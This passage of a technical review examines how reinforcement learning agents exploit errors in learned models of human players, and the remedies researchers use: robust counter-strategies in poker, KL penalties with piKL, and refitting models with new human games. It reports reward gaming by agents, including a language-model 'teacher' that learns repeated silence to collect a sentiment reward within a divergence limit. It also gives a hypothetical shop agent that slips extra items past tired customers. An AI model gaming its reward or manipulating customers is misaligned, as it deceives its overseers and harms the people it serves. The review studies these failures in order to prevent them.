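The average in that expression is over the situations that the trained agent reaches in simulation. Behaviour cloning instead reduces the model's error in the situations that people reached when a person also played the agent's role. More records reduce that error quickly. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that, under suitable conditions, the divergence between a cloned policy and the original shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of recorded episodes, but this divergence is averaged over episodes that the original policy plays.

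The best-known result on this kind of mismatch comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. If an imitator performing a task alone errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations its human expert visits, its total loss over $T$ timesteps can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$, where the loss at each timestep is at most 1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that the first mistake comes at timestep $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and an imitator that never recovers incurs the maximum loss at each of the remaining $T-t+1$ timesteps. For small $\epsilon$, the expected loss is about $\epsilon T^2/2$. This accumulation of loss after a first mistake is called compounding error.

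The arithmetic is almost the same as for the two copies of a game, but a low imitation error guarantees less for a training partner than for a lone imitator. A lone imitator leaves familiar situations only through its own mistakes, so if $\epsilon$ is zero it never leaves them and loses nothing. A player model can also be led out of them by the agent it plays with, so its error on the recorded situations can be zero while $\Delta$ is as large as the game allows.

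Later results for imitators that act alone are less pessimistic. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that when the expert always makes the same move in the same situation, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy can grow linearly with $T$. This requires the usual cross-entropy loss, one network for all timesteps, and a class of policies that includes the expert's. For experts who act partly at random, as people do, the paper proves that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, though growth becomes linear again under a condition similar to recoverability. All of these results assume that the imitator acts alone, so they do not limit how much a reinforcement learning agent can exploit a player model's errors.

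*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) constructs a game to show how exploitable an imitation-learned model can be. A mediator, such as a route-planning app, recommends actions to a group of users, and a learner copies it from records. The copy gives exactly the same recommendations as the original in every recorded situation. But when one user ignores a recommendation, the game moves to a situation that never occurs while everyone obeys. The copy's advice can then be poor for the rest of the game, so the incentive to disobey exceeds that under the original mediator by an amount proportional to the game's length. Even infinitely many records would not help, because none of them would contain the missing situation.

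Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, extend the point to players who choose their own moves. They prove that matching the records perfectly is enough if the records cover every possible situation. If some situations are missing, the only general guarantee is that the loss cannot exceed the total reward at stake. They also show that matching how often each situation occurs is not enough. In one of their cooperative games, a policy visits all three situations exactly as often as the expert does but averages −1 point per timestep, while the expert averages 2/3.

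*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) measures the mismatch between a policy and the data. The measure is the largest ratio, over all pairs of situation and action, of how often the policy produces the pair to how often it appears in the data. The paper's bound multiplies the model's average error on the data by the average of this ratio for the trained policy and the policy it is compared with. Suppose one situation makes up 1 in 10,000 recorded timesteps, and the model's error is 0.5 there and zero everywhere else. Its average error on the data is 0.00005. For an agent that spends a tenth of its time in that situation, the average error is 0.05, a thousand times larger. If the agent reaches a situation that is missing from the data, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

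Large ratios are also likely in practice. Ross and Bagnell explain that a model can badly underestimate the costs in regions with little data, and an optimizer will favor those regions because their predicted costs are low. Data are sparse in those regions because a human partner would not have gone there.

Another version of the bound, in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, has one term for the model's error on the data and another for the distance between the trained policy and the policy that collected the data, which here is that of the people who played in the agent's position. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* shows that both terms grow with the square of the game's effective length, and that adversarial imitation, the approach behind GAIL, makes only the first linear. The second disappears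 only if the agent plays as those people did and so learns nothing new. A KL penalty works by limiting the distance between the two policies.

### Choosing the policy that looks best

So far the agent's policy has been fixed. Training selects a policy because its simulated score is high, and selection inflates the score by itself. Suppose the model is unbiased, so that for each candidate policy the error $\Delta(\pi)$ is random with an average of zero. The average of a maximum is never less than the maximum of the averages, so

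$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_\pi J(\pi,\hat h)\big] \ge \max_\pi J(\pi,h).$$

On average, the winning policy's simulated score is at least as high as the best real score among the candidates, and therefore at least as high as the winner's own real score. A policy can win because it is good or because it has a large error in its favour, and such errors matter more as the number of candidates grows. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse.

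In a made-up game, an ordinary move succeeds 80% of the time with people, and the model predicts this correctly. The agent also has twenty odd moves that never appear in the data, each of which would succeed 30% of the time with people. Without data on these moves, the model gives them success rates that are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The highest of twenty such numbers averages $20/21$, or about 95%, and the chance that at least one exceeds 80% is $1 - 0.8^{20}$, or about 99%. The agent picks the move with the highest predicted rate, so it almost always drops the ordinary move. It then succeeds about 95% of the time in simulation but 30% of the time with people. The switch appears to raise its success rate by 15 percentage points, but the rate with people falls by 50 points, and the model now overestimates it by 65.

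The result depends on how many odd moves the agent can try:

| Odd moves available | Chance the agent drops the ordinary move | Average success in simulation | Average success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 20% | 82% | 70% |
| 5 | 67% | 88% | 46% |
| 20 | 99% | 95% | 31% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 99% | 30% |

As the agent searches more widely, its results improve in simulation but get worse against real players. Testing the model on new human games would not reveal its errors, because people don't make the odd moves that trigger them and the model is accurate on ordinary moves.

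The model in this example overrates the odd moves, giving them 50% on average instead of 30%, but it could mislead the agent even without that bias. Suppose that it instead predicts certain success for a random 30% of odd moves and certain failure for the rest. Its predictions are correct on average, yet the chance that at least one of the twenty looks certain to succeed is $1 - 0.7^{20}$, which is more than 99.9%. If the predictions are instead spread evenly between 0 and 60%, they still average 30%, but none can beat the ordinary move's 80%, so the agent keeps the ordinary move. The agent's choice depends on how widely the errors scatter compared with the real advantage of the ordinary move, so an overconfident model is dangerous even if it is right on average.

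In a trained system too, a model can have a low average error while the agent earns much more in simulation than in reality. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), an agent trained against learned models of other programs earned about 1.0 more per interaction in simulation than in the real environment, throughout training. On an evenly spaced grid of test points, the model's error averaged about zero and never exceeded 0.012, which the paper notes is too small to produce the gap directly. The opponents were programs, and selection may not have caused the gap, but an accuracy check would have missed the problem.

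The cost to the final agent has a simple limit. Let $\pi^*$ be the true best response to people and $\hat\pi$ the policy with the highest simulated score. Since $\hat\pi$ looks at least as good as $\pi^*$ in simulation,

$$J(\pi^*,h) - J(\hat\pi,h) \le \Delta(\hat\pi) - \Delta(\pi^*).$$

The agent can lose reward because the model forecasts too high a return for the chosen policy or too low a return for the best one. Lobel and Parr use this argument to show that the loss is at most twice the largest forecast error. Carroll and colleagues estimated the same kind of loss in Overcooked by training a "gold standard" agent directly with the held-out proxy. The gap between its score and that of an agent trained with the other player model measures the loss from that model's errors, as long as the proxy plays as the person would.

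### From possible to likely

Proofs of this kind can establish when exploitation is possible and what would rule it out, but not how often it happens. Tang and colleagues proved their point with a single game designed for the purpose. The bounds describe the worst game and the worst pattern of errors. For a long game, they can allow a gap of three quarters of the total score, as in the 400-step example, so the actual harm could be anywhere from none to severe.

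The twenty-moves example also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the model's response to each odd move is an independent random number. A neural network generalizes from similar situations, so its response to a slightly unusual move may be sensible, or it may make the same mistake about all twenty. The agent also has to find the weakness during training, and a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves its policy in small steps may never try the move that would expose it.

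How much an agent can gain by exploiting a cloned policy depends on the game. Bergerault and colleagues show that if each expert's policy is the best choice whatever the others do, this possible gain shrinks to zero as the cloning error does. Games that depend on conventions, such as Hanabi, are far from meeting this condition.

One could search for the worst case directly. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) shows that, under a smoothness condition, the largest forecast error is at most a constant times the best score in a second reinforcement learning problem, where the reward at each timestep is the model's prediction error. An agent trained on that problem looks for situations the model predicts poorly. But computing its reward requires knowing how the real environment responds. Here, that means putting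 real people in the odd situations the agent reaches and recording what they do, which the player model was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Four kinds of error

The bounds treat all errors alike, but errors can harm an agent in different ways. A player model may be less skilled than the people it imitates. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* that cloned policies often play clearly worse than the average of their own training data. The records contain people's mistakes, and a network that only predicts the next move may struggle to match players who plan ahead. In Carroll and colleagues' two hardest kitchens, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, pairs of cloned cooks scored well below the human average. An agent trained with such a partner learns to do too much itself and never learns to rely on a good partner. Its simulated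 score may be lower than its score with people, so this error can make an agent worse without any sign of exploitation.

Model exploitation, in the strict sense, comes from the model's arbitrary responses to moves it has not seen. The simplest form of cloning, a version of which appears in *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, counts how often each action followed each situation, adds one to every count, and converts the counts to probabilities. With six possible actions, each gets a probability of 1/6 in a situation that was never recorded, whatever people would do there. A neural network's output is less predictable, but it is based on no more evidence. Hu and colleagues warn that an agent can develop new conventions that work only because of these undefined responses. Real partners may be confused by them, stop playing normally, or even quit because the agent seems to make no sense.

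Imitators have the same weakness in competitive games. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) describes how to beat an imitator at Connect4, a game with about four trillion positions. The opponent steers the game into positions outside the imitator's data, waits for a mistake, and then plays perfectly to win. An agent that learned this strategy against a model of human players would probably do worse against humans, who can see four discs in a row even on an unfamiliar board.

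A third error, already seen in the cloned cooks, is that a fixed model does not adapt to the agent. A real person's policy depends on the agent's policy and on how long the two have played together, so the agent can do better or worse with people than with the model. Partners might learn what an odd move means and respond well to it more often, or they might lose patience. Opponents who keep losing to the same trick will usually learn to avoid it. A recurrent player model can reproduce the adaptation in the games it was trained on, but the people in those games were adapting to other people.

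Finally, some kinds of player may be missing from the model. If they make up a share $q$ of real players, and the agent scores $J_1$ with the kinds of player in the model and $J_2$ with the missing ones, the simulated average is too high by $q(J_1 - J_2)$. Suppose a tenth of players are missing, and the agent scores 150 with the others but 30 with them. The real average is 138, only 12 points below the simulated one, even though one player in ten has a very bad game.

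### Human weaknesses and human wishes

An agent can also exploit weaknesses that people really have. Chess players blunder more when their time is running out, so an agent that keeps the position complicated until its opponent has ten seconds left will win more games, both in an accurate simulation and against people. Because the gain carries over, this is not model exploitation, and in a competitive game it is good play. But an agent in a shop might learn that tired customers rarely notice an extra item in the basket. The extra sales would also be real, so the agent would pass a test of whether simulated gains carry over.

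Accurate predictions of behaviour also don't reveal what people want. Two people might always take the long way home, one because she enjoys the view and the other because he has never heard of the short cut. Their records are identical, so a perfect model of their behaviour would be identical too, but a helpful guide should tell only the second about the short cut. Recorded moves contain no rewards, so for tasks where human values define the goal, *Demonstration-Regularized RL* uses a separate dataset in which people say which of two episodes they prefer.

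Suppose a player model were perfect, with the right probabilities for every kind of person, in every situation and after any history with the agent. Then $\Delta(\pi)$ would be zero for every policy, and the agent would have none of the four kinds of error to exploit. A best response to the model would also be a best response to people, though training might still fail to find that response, as it does when an agent learns to free-ride. The agent would also become better at exploiting real human weaknesses, since the model would include all of them. That would matter little in Overcooked, where everyone wants more soup, but a shop or a chatbot company would still have to find out separately whether people were glad of what the agent got them to do.

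## Methods that limit exploitation of the model

A best response is computed as if the player model were certain to be correct. Researchers can limit the harm from the model's errors by training the agent for the possibility that the model is wrong, keeping the agent close to what people already do, or correcting the model with new data. The first method comes from research on computer poker, where a program tries to exploit an opponent's habits without becoming exploitable itself.

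### Partial reliance on an opponent model

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) began by measuring how badly a plain best response can fail in two-player Texas hold'em. To model an opponent, they typically watched it play 5 million hands against a simple program that called or raised at random, and counted how often the opponent chose each action in each situation. In situations they had not observed, the model always called. The full game has about $9 \times 10^{17}$ states, so they grouped similar hands to reduce it to about 6 billion, and computed a best response in the smaller game.

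Their alternative, the restricted Nash response, assumes that the opponent follows the model $\hat h$ in a share $p$ of hands and in the rest plays whatever policy $h'$ is worst for the agent. The agent cannot tell which kind of hand it is in, so its policy solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{h'} \big[\,p\,J(\pi,\hat h) + (1-p)\,J(\pi,h')\,\big].$$

With $p = 1$, this is the best response to the model, and with $p = 0$, it is an equilibrium strategy that ignores the model. Johanson and colleagues proved that for any $p$ above zero, no other policy with an equal or smaller worst-case loss wins more from the model.

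They tested both methods against eight poker programs, choosing $p$ so that the worst-case loss was near 100 millibets per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets per hand. The table gives winnings for four of the modelled opponents, but each average covers all eight programs.

| Opponent modelled | Best response, against that opponent | Best response, average | Restricted response, against that opponent | Restricted response, average |
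|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

All six best responses aimed at other opponents lost to A60, a very weak program. The restricted responses gave up much of the profit from the weakest opponents but no longer lost heavily to the rest. An equilibrium strategy that used no opponent model averaged 56, so the restricted responses' advantage over it came mostly from games against the modeled opponent.

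Johanson and colleagues also built players that switched among four counter-strategies during a match, and tested them against two competition programs they had not modeled. The player with restricted responses won more than the equilibrium strategy, while the one with plain best responses did poorly. Each restricted response took less than a day to compute on an ordinary processor of the time, but the millions of observed hands the method needed were a greater burden.

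A single $p$ for the whole game turned out to be too crude. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, modelled an overly aggressive program called Orange. As they raised $p$, their agent won more from the model, but its results against Orange itself eventually got markedly worse, which is direct evidence of model exploitation. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising $p$ made the agent both easier to beat and worse at beating Orange. A model fitted to games that Orange had played against itself was useless, because those games left out every situation that Orange avoids. Records of people playing with people likewise leave out the situations that people avoid.

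Their remedy, the data-biased response, sets the reliance on the model separately for each situation $s$. In one version it is

$$p(s) = p_{\max}\,\frac{n(s)}{n(s)+1},$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of times they had seen the opponent act there. If $p_{\max}$ is 1, the agent relies on the model half the time after one observation and 90% of the time after nine. With no observations it prepares for the worst. This version did not overfit even at $p_{\max} = 1$, and a similar rule produced useful strategies from Orange's games against itself. A cruder rule, which relied on the model fully after a single observation, still overfitted, so thin data can mislead an agent as well as missing data.

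There is no data on any of the twenty unusual moves in the earlier example. An agent trained this way would predict that each one fails and would keep the ordinary move. It would also reject an untried move that was better.

These methods are hard to carry over to cooperation for two reasons. First, the worst possible partner is much worse than the worst possible opponent. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, where neither cook can make a soup alone, a partner who does nothing holds the score to zero whatever the agent does. The second term of the restricted Nash formula is then zero for every policy, so the agent learns a plain best response. Setting the reliance by situation avoids this problem, since the agent can learn to stay where it has data. Second, however, that approach requires situations that recur often enough for the agent to have useful counts of them. Poker researchers made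 situations recur by grouping hands, but two long games of Hanabi will almost never pass through the same situation.

### A penalty for moving away from human play

A behaviour-cloned policy can replace the counts. It gives a low probability to moves that people rarely make, so a designer can penalise the agent for choosing them. This KL penalty grows with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's action probabilities and those of a reference policy, called the anchor policy.

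Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, built a family of planning methods on this idea and named the central one piKL. In a given situation, let $\tau(a)$ be the anchor's probability for move $a$, and let $Q(a)$ be the total future reward that a search predicts if the agent makes that move. The agent chooses its probabilities $\pi(a)$ to maximize

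$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the price of moving away from the anchor. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ to zero, while requiring the probabilities to add up to one, gives $\log \pi(a) = \log \tau(a) + Q(a)/\lambda + \text{constant}$. Therefore

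$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, \exp\!\big(Q(a)/\lambda\big).$$

When $\lambda$ is very large, the exponential is nearly the same for every move and the agent copies the anchor. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the agent takes the move with the highest predicted reward. A move with an anchor probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its predicted reward. Jacob and colleagues proved that, after enough iterations of their algorithm, the divergence from the anchor is at most $D/\lambda$, where $D$ is an upper bound on the possible reward.

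Take the odd move again. The ordinary move succeeds 80% of the time, and the player model wrongly predicts 95% for the best-looking odd one. Suppose the anchor gives the ordinary move a probability of 0.5 and the odd move 0.001. The agent prefers the ordinary move when

$$0.80 + \lambda \log 0.5 \;>\; 0.95 + \lambda \log 0.001,$$

which means $\lambda > 0.15/\log 500 \approx 0.024$. At $\lambda = 0.01$ the agent is about 6,500 times as likely to make the odd move as the ordinary one, and at $\lambda = 0.05$ it is 25 times less likely. Even if the model predicted certain success, a $\lambda$ above 0.032 would be enough, because the predicted advantage could be no larger than 0.2.

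The calculation doesn't include how well the move works with real people, so the same penalty would hold the agent to an 80% success rate even if the odd move really did succeed 95% of the time. The penalty protects against the model's errors but also discourages good moves that people seldom make, and the designer has to choose $\lambda$ without knowing how large those errors are.

A moderate penalty can have little downside. In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues tested piKL against six copies of a policy cloned from human games. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.1$, piKL predicted human moves about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored slightly higher than search without a penalty and predicted human moves slightly better. Because the opponents were clones, the scores do not show how well piKL would do against people.

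The method can also improve player models by adding some of the lookahead that cloned policies lack. For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used a standard tree search that approximately solves a closely related problem. The search raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated about 1,900, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. With some settings, it won more than 90% of games against the unaided clone and still predicted people's moves better than the clone did.

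### piKL-IL and piKL-BR

In their 2022 work on Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used piKL once to improve the player model and again to train the agent. The first step, piKL-IL, works as follows:

1. Train a behaviour-cloned policy on human games. It remains the anchor throughout.
2. Generate new games in which both players choose their moves by piKL search. Each player gets its own $\lambda$, drawn from a range centred on 1, 2, 5 or 10.
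3. Train a new network to imitate these games, with the centre of that range as an extra input.

The search needs an estimate of the cards a player cannot see, so another network learns to predict a player's own hand from the game so far. The procedure can repeat, with the new network guiding the next round of search, but one round was enough in Hanabi.

The clone averaged 19.72 points when playing with a copy of itself. The new model averaged 21.81 with its input set to 10 and 22.66 with it set to 1, so changing the input adjusts the model's skill, and one network can simulate a population of players. The additional skill comes from search rather than from records of better players. This assumes that strong players differ from average ones mainly by choosing moves that earn more. Jacob and colleagues found some support for this in chess, where search improved predictions most for players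 rated above those the model had learned from. But search near an average player's policy will not produce conventions that only experts use.

The second step, piKL-BR, trains the agent against this population. It uses Q-learning, in which a network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the future reward from making move $a$ in situation $s$, and improves the estimate from experience. Ordinary Q-learning favours the move with the highest estimate. In piKL-BR the agent instead favours

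$$\arg\max_a \big[\,Q(s,a) + \lambda \log \tau(a \mid s)\,\big],$$

which is the most probable move under the piKL formula. The rule governs which moves the agent practises, and also which later moves it assumes when it estimates the value of the present one. The reward itself stays the same.

Hu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 here. If rewards are in Hanabi points, the agent prefers a move with an anchor probability of 0.001 over one with a probability of 0.5 only if it expects the first to earn about 0.62 points more. This light penalty mostly affects choices between moves of similar value, and it steers the agent away from obscure moves whose only advantage is a slightly better response from the simulated partner. During play, they added another piKL search, with the trained agent as its anchor and $\lambda = 2$, to catch serious blunders in situations the agent had never encountered.

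For comparison, Hu and colleagues trained a plain best response to the clone. It averaged 23.19 points with the clone, while two copies of the clone averaged 19.72 together. They suspected that the agent had learned to exploit the clone's errors, though a strong player can also raise a weak partner's score without doing so. With human partners, their full method did slightly better than the plain best response, but the differences could be due to chance.

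The method required a lot of data and computation. The clone needed records of about 240,000 human games, and few games have archives of that size. Generating 250,000 searched games took 500 graphics processors 42 hours, or about 21,000 processor-hours, before the agent's own training began.

### The Diplomacy tournament

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues tested human-anchored training with people on a larger scale, in no-press Diplomacy, where players cannot send messages and can signal their intentions only through their moves. Their Diplodocus agents learned by self-play in which every player used piKL with a human-cloned anchor. The algorithm repeatedly drew a new $\lambda$ for each player from a set of values, which prepared the agent both for opponents who stayed close to the clone and for those who relied more on planning. In actual games, the agent used a very low $\lambda$ for itself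 after the first turn, so the human data shaped its expectations of other players much more than it restricted its own final choice of move.

The tournament had 62 human participants and 200 games, each with one program and six people. All players were anonymous. The participants knew that each game included a program but not which player it was. Four programs played 50 games each. Two were versions of Diplodocus. The third, BRBot, was an approximate best response to the clone with no penalty on its own play, and the fourth, DORA, had learned by self-play without human data. The ranking covered the 43 players, human and program, with at least five games, and used a rating that adjusts for the strength of the opposition and the starting position.

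| Program | Rank | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 4 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 4 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 3 |

An equal share of each game would be 14.3%. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and each picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest.

The tournament is good evidence that training with human data helps in a game of this kind. Diplodocus-High finished 14 percentage points above DORA, nearly three times the standard error of the difference, although the two also used different search algorithms. The evidence for the penalty is much weaker. The gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot was 4 points with a standard error of almost 6, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the results do not clearly separate the two. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games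 too early. BRBot, a plain best response to a cloned model and so the method most open to model exploitation, ranked above all but three of the human players.

The gap was clear against other programs, where more games were possible. In a mixed population of agents, the Diplodocus versions scored 29% and 28%, compared with 18% for BRBot, with standard errors of about 1 percentage point. An agent that began self-play with networks fitted to human games, but trained without a penalty, scored 15%, and its predictions of human moves got worse as training went on.

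### When the anchor is itself a learned model

The penalty measures the agent's distance from the cloned policy, but the designer cares about its distance from people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show that the distance from people can be very large even when the distance from the clone is small. Suppose people never make a certain move, but the clone gives it a probability of 0.001. An agent that matches the clone exactly has zero divergence from the clone but infinite divergence from people. Fitting the clone to human records makes the divergence of people from the clone small, but does not limit the agent's divergence from people.

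Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the recorded behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. Write $K(x)$ for the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies $x$. Suppose an event $E$ happens that has never happened before, and let $U$ be the agent's reward function. For any target score $v$ below the highest one that the imitator's own predictions allow, there is a policy that beats $v$ and whose total divergence from the imitator is at most proportional to

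$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d.$$

Here $\xi$ is the probability that the imitator assigned to the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant. The formula contains neither the human policy nor the length of the remaining episode.

The proof relies on programs that the records cannot rule out. For every program that fits people's past behaviour, there is another that behaves identically until $E$ occurs and then switches to pursuing reward. The second program is longer by at most $\Delta$ bits, so its weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the first. Since $E$ has never occurred, no record contradicts it. If $\Delta$ is 20, the imitator assigns the switch a probability of at least about one in a million. An agent that always switches incurs a divergence of at most $\log 2^{20}$, or about 14, and does so only once, because the imitator then predicts that the behaviour will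 continue. More human data hardly helps. It makes the simplest event that has not yet happened slightly more complicated, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this effect grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The same thing could happen in a game if the anchor has a memory. Suppose an odd habit earns 0.05 extra points per move in simulation for 50 moves, a total of 2.5, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If the anchor evaluates each move separately and always assigns the habit a probability 500 times lower than normal play, the penalty totals about 31 points and the agent will not adopt the habit. If the anchor instead predicts more odd moves after the first, and from then on assigns the habit the same probability as normal play, the penalty totals only about 0.6 points, less than the habit earns. Recurrent player models are useful because they learn a partner's habits,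 but this problem could occur when one is used as the anchor.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in a language model. Mixtral played a student, and a reinforcement learning agent played a teacher. Another network scored the student's replies for positive sentiment, and that score was the agent's reward. The agent's anchor was also unmodified Mixtral. The researchers first tried a fixed penalty for each token (a small unit of text). Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty hardly mattered, or the penalty was so high that the agent never learned anything. They then gave each conversation a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats on total divergence from the anchor. A limit of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the anchor would do once in about 22,000 conversations.

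With the limit at 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. The agent used most of its allowance on the first few silences, after which the language model predicted that the silence would continue. With the limit at 10 nats, the agent produced this silence only part of the time. A second language model, comparing pairs of transcripts, preferred the unmodified teacher to the 20-nat one in 89% of cases and to the 10-nat one in 85%. Real teachers surely respond with repeated silence in fewer than one conversation in 22,000, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than its limit suggested.

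The theorem describes an ideal imitator that no one can build, and Cohen and colleagues accept that present systems are too weak to show the failure exactly as predicted. The experiment used only a few training runs and a crude reward. Still, it shows that a limit on divergence from a learned model can permit behaviour that no one would call human. In Hanabi and Diplomacy, by contrast, the score comes from the game itself, so an agent cannot gain from an overly favourable judgement.

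One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of models that all explain the records reasonably well and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three such models give an odd move probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0, and the ordinary move the rest, the pessimistic imitator gives the odd move 0 and the ordinary move 0.998. As long as one model in the set is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do, so a limit on divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from people.

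The probabilities in the example add up to 0.998. In the remaining 0.2% of cases, the agent has to ask a person what to do. These requests become rarer over time, but a game partner that pauses for advice in unfamiliar positions may be of little use while it is still learning. The method also keeps the agent close to human behaviour even where people play badly. The largest obstacle is that no one knows how to compute it for a realistic model. A few separately trained networks might approximate it, though they could all overlook the same possibility.

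### Correcting the player model with new games

All the methods so far leave the model's errors in place. Researchers can instead use the agent to find those errors. They train an agent against the current player model, have people play with it, add the new games to the records, refit the model and train the agent again. *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017) describes this cycle for a network that predicts physical motion, and reports that it improves performance by reducing the mismatch between the data and the situations the controller reaches. Ross and Bagnell's method guarantees near-optimal performance if a good model exists and the data cover the situations a near-optimal policy would reach.

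In the twenty-moves example, the first agent makes the odd move with the highest predicted success. In a hundred games with people, that move works about 30% of the time, and the refitted model predicts about the same rate. The next agent tries the second most overrated move. On average, four of the twenty moves have an initial predicted success rate above 80%, so it takes about four rounds and 400 human games before the agent settles on the ordinary move. With a hundred odd moves, it takes about twenty rounds. Unlike a KL penalty, this process would also find an odd move that really was better than the ordinary one.

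Every round takes more human time. The early participants have to play with an agent that is exploiting a faulty model, and if some of them quit, the new records will overrepresent patient people. Human players also learn, whereas the laws of physical motion stay the same in every round, so games recorded with the first agent may not show how people would treat the fourth. The case for using the method with human players therefore rests mostly on theory and on results from physics.

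New games are worth most where they expose large errors, and Dann and colleagues (2026) choose them for that purpose. Their policy-aware simulator learning treats the fitting of a simulator as a contest between the model and an adversary:

$$\min_{\hat M}\, \max_\pi \,\big|J(\pi, M) - J(\pi, \hat M)\big|,$$

where $M$ is the real environment, $\hat M$ the learned simulator and $J$ the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in each. The adversary looks for the policy whose simulated score is most wrong, and the model changes to reduce that error. In practice, one network, the critic, learns to tell real outcomes from simulated ones. An error-seeking agent gathers new data where the critic finds a large difference, and the researchers refit the simulator and repeat.

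The tests used simulated machines such as a pendulum and a hopping robot. In one experiment, the initial data under-represented situations where the motion changes abruptly. Compared with ordinary fitting, the method cut prediction error in the sensitive situations by factors of 1.55 to 2.2. Average error fell in four of the five tasks but rose in the pendulum task, because improving the model's accuracy in difficult situations made it less accurate in easy ones.

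A second experiment tested more directly whether simulated gains carry over. Dann and colleagues trained new agents entirely inside the learned simulators, then ran them in the real environment, here a standard physics program. Agents trained with their method came close to the best possible reward in all four tasks. Agents trained in a comparison simulator, which was fitted in the ordinary way to data that a reward-seeking agent had gathered in the real environment, failed in three of the four. The simulator evidently needed data from the situations it predicted wrongly, not just more data from competent play.

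Each simulator in that experiment required a million timesteps in the real environment. Doing the same with human players would take about 55 times as much play as Carroll and colleagues collected for each kitchen, and the players would be paired throughout with an agent that seeks out the situations where people are hardest to predict.

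## Tests against held-out player models

Researchers often test the finished agent with a held-out proxy before, or instead of, testing it with people. They fit separate models to two parts of the human games, train the agent with one model and test it with the other, as Carroll and colleagues did in Overcooked.

Tests against held-out player models are easy to run and repeat. In Hanabi, Dizdarević and colleagues ran 15,000 games for every seating order of every team they compared, far more than volunteers could play.

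Let $\hat h_1$ be the model used in training, $\hat h_2$ the held-out proxy, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ the amounts by which each overstates the agent's score with people. The drop from one score to the other is

$$J(\pi,\hat h_1) - J(\pi,\hat h_2) = \Delta_1(\pi) - \Delta_2(\pi).$$

This test can't detect errors that the training and held-out models share, so a small drop in the agent's performance can mean that both models are accurate or that both are wrong in the same way.

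In the earlier example with twenty odd moves, the agent replaces an ordinary move that succeeds 80% of the time with an odd one that succeeds about 95% of the time in simulation but 30% with people. If the proxy's predictions for odd moves are independent of the first model's, the chosen move succeeds 50% of the time on average against the proxy, and the test exposes the mistake. If the proxy instead repeats the first model's prediction for a share $c$ of the odd moves, the average held-out score is $0.95c + 0.5(1-c)$, which exceeds 80% when $c$ is above two thirds. The test then ranks the exploiting agent above one that kept the ordinary move.

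Carroll and colleagues trained their two models on separate halves of one dataset. The models shared a source of players, a filter and a set of hand-written features, and the same situations were missing from both halves.

Tests against held-out player models probably also miss errors in rare behaviour. Fukushima and Puphal found human-only conventions missing from a clone of human Hanabi players trained on 1,700 games. People sometimes play their newest card without a hint about it, and these plays fail much less often than expected from the literal information alone. When the clone made such plays, 95.5% failed, though this figure is based on few plays. The clone had learned that people make these plays but not when. A clone fitted to a similar number of a self-taught agent's games kept most of that agent's conventions, so cloning itself was not the problem. Unhinted plays of the newest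 card make up only about 1% of the human data, and two clones fitted to separate halves of that data would probably both get them wrong.

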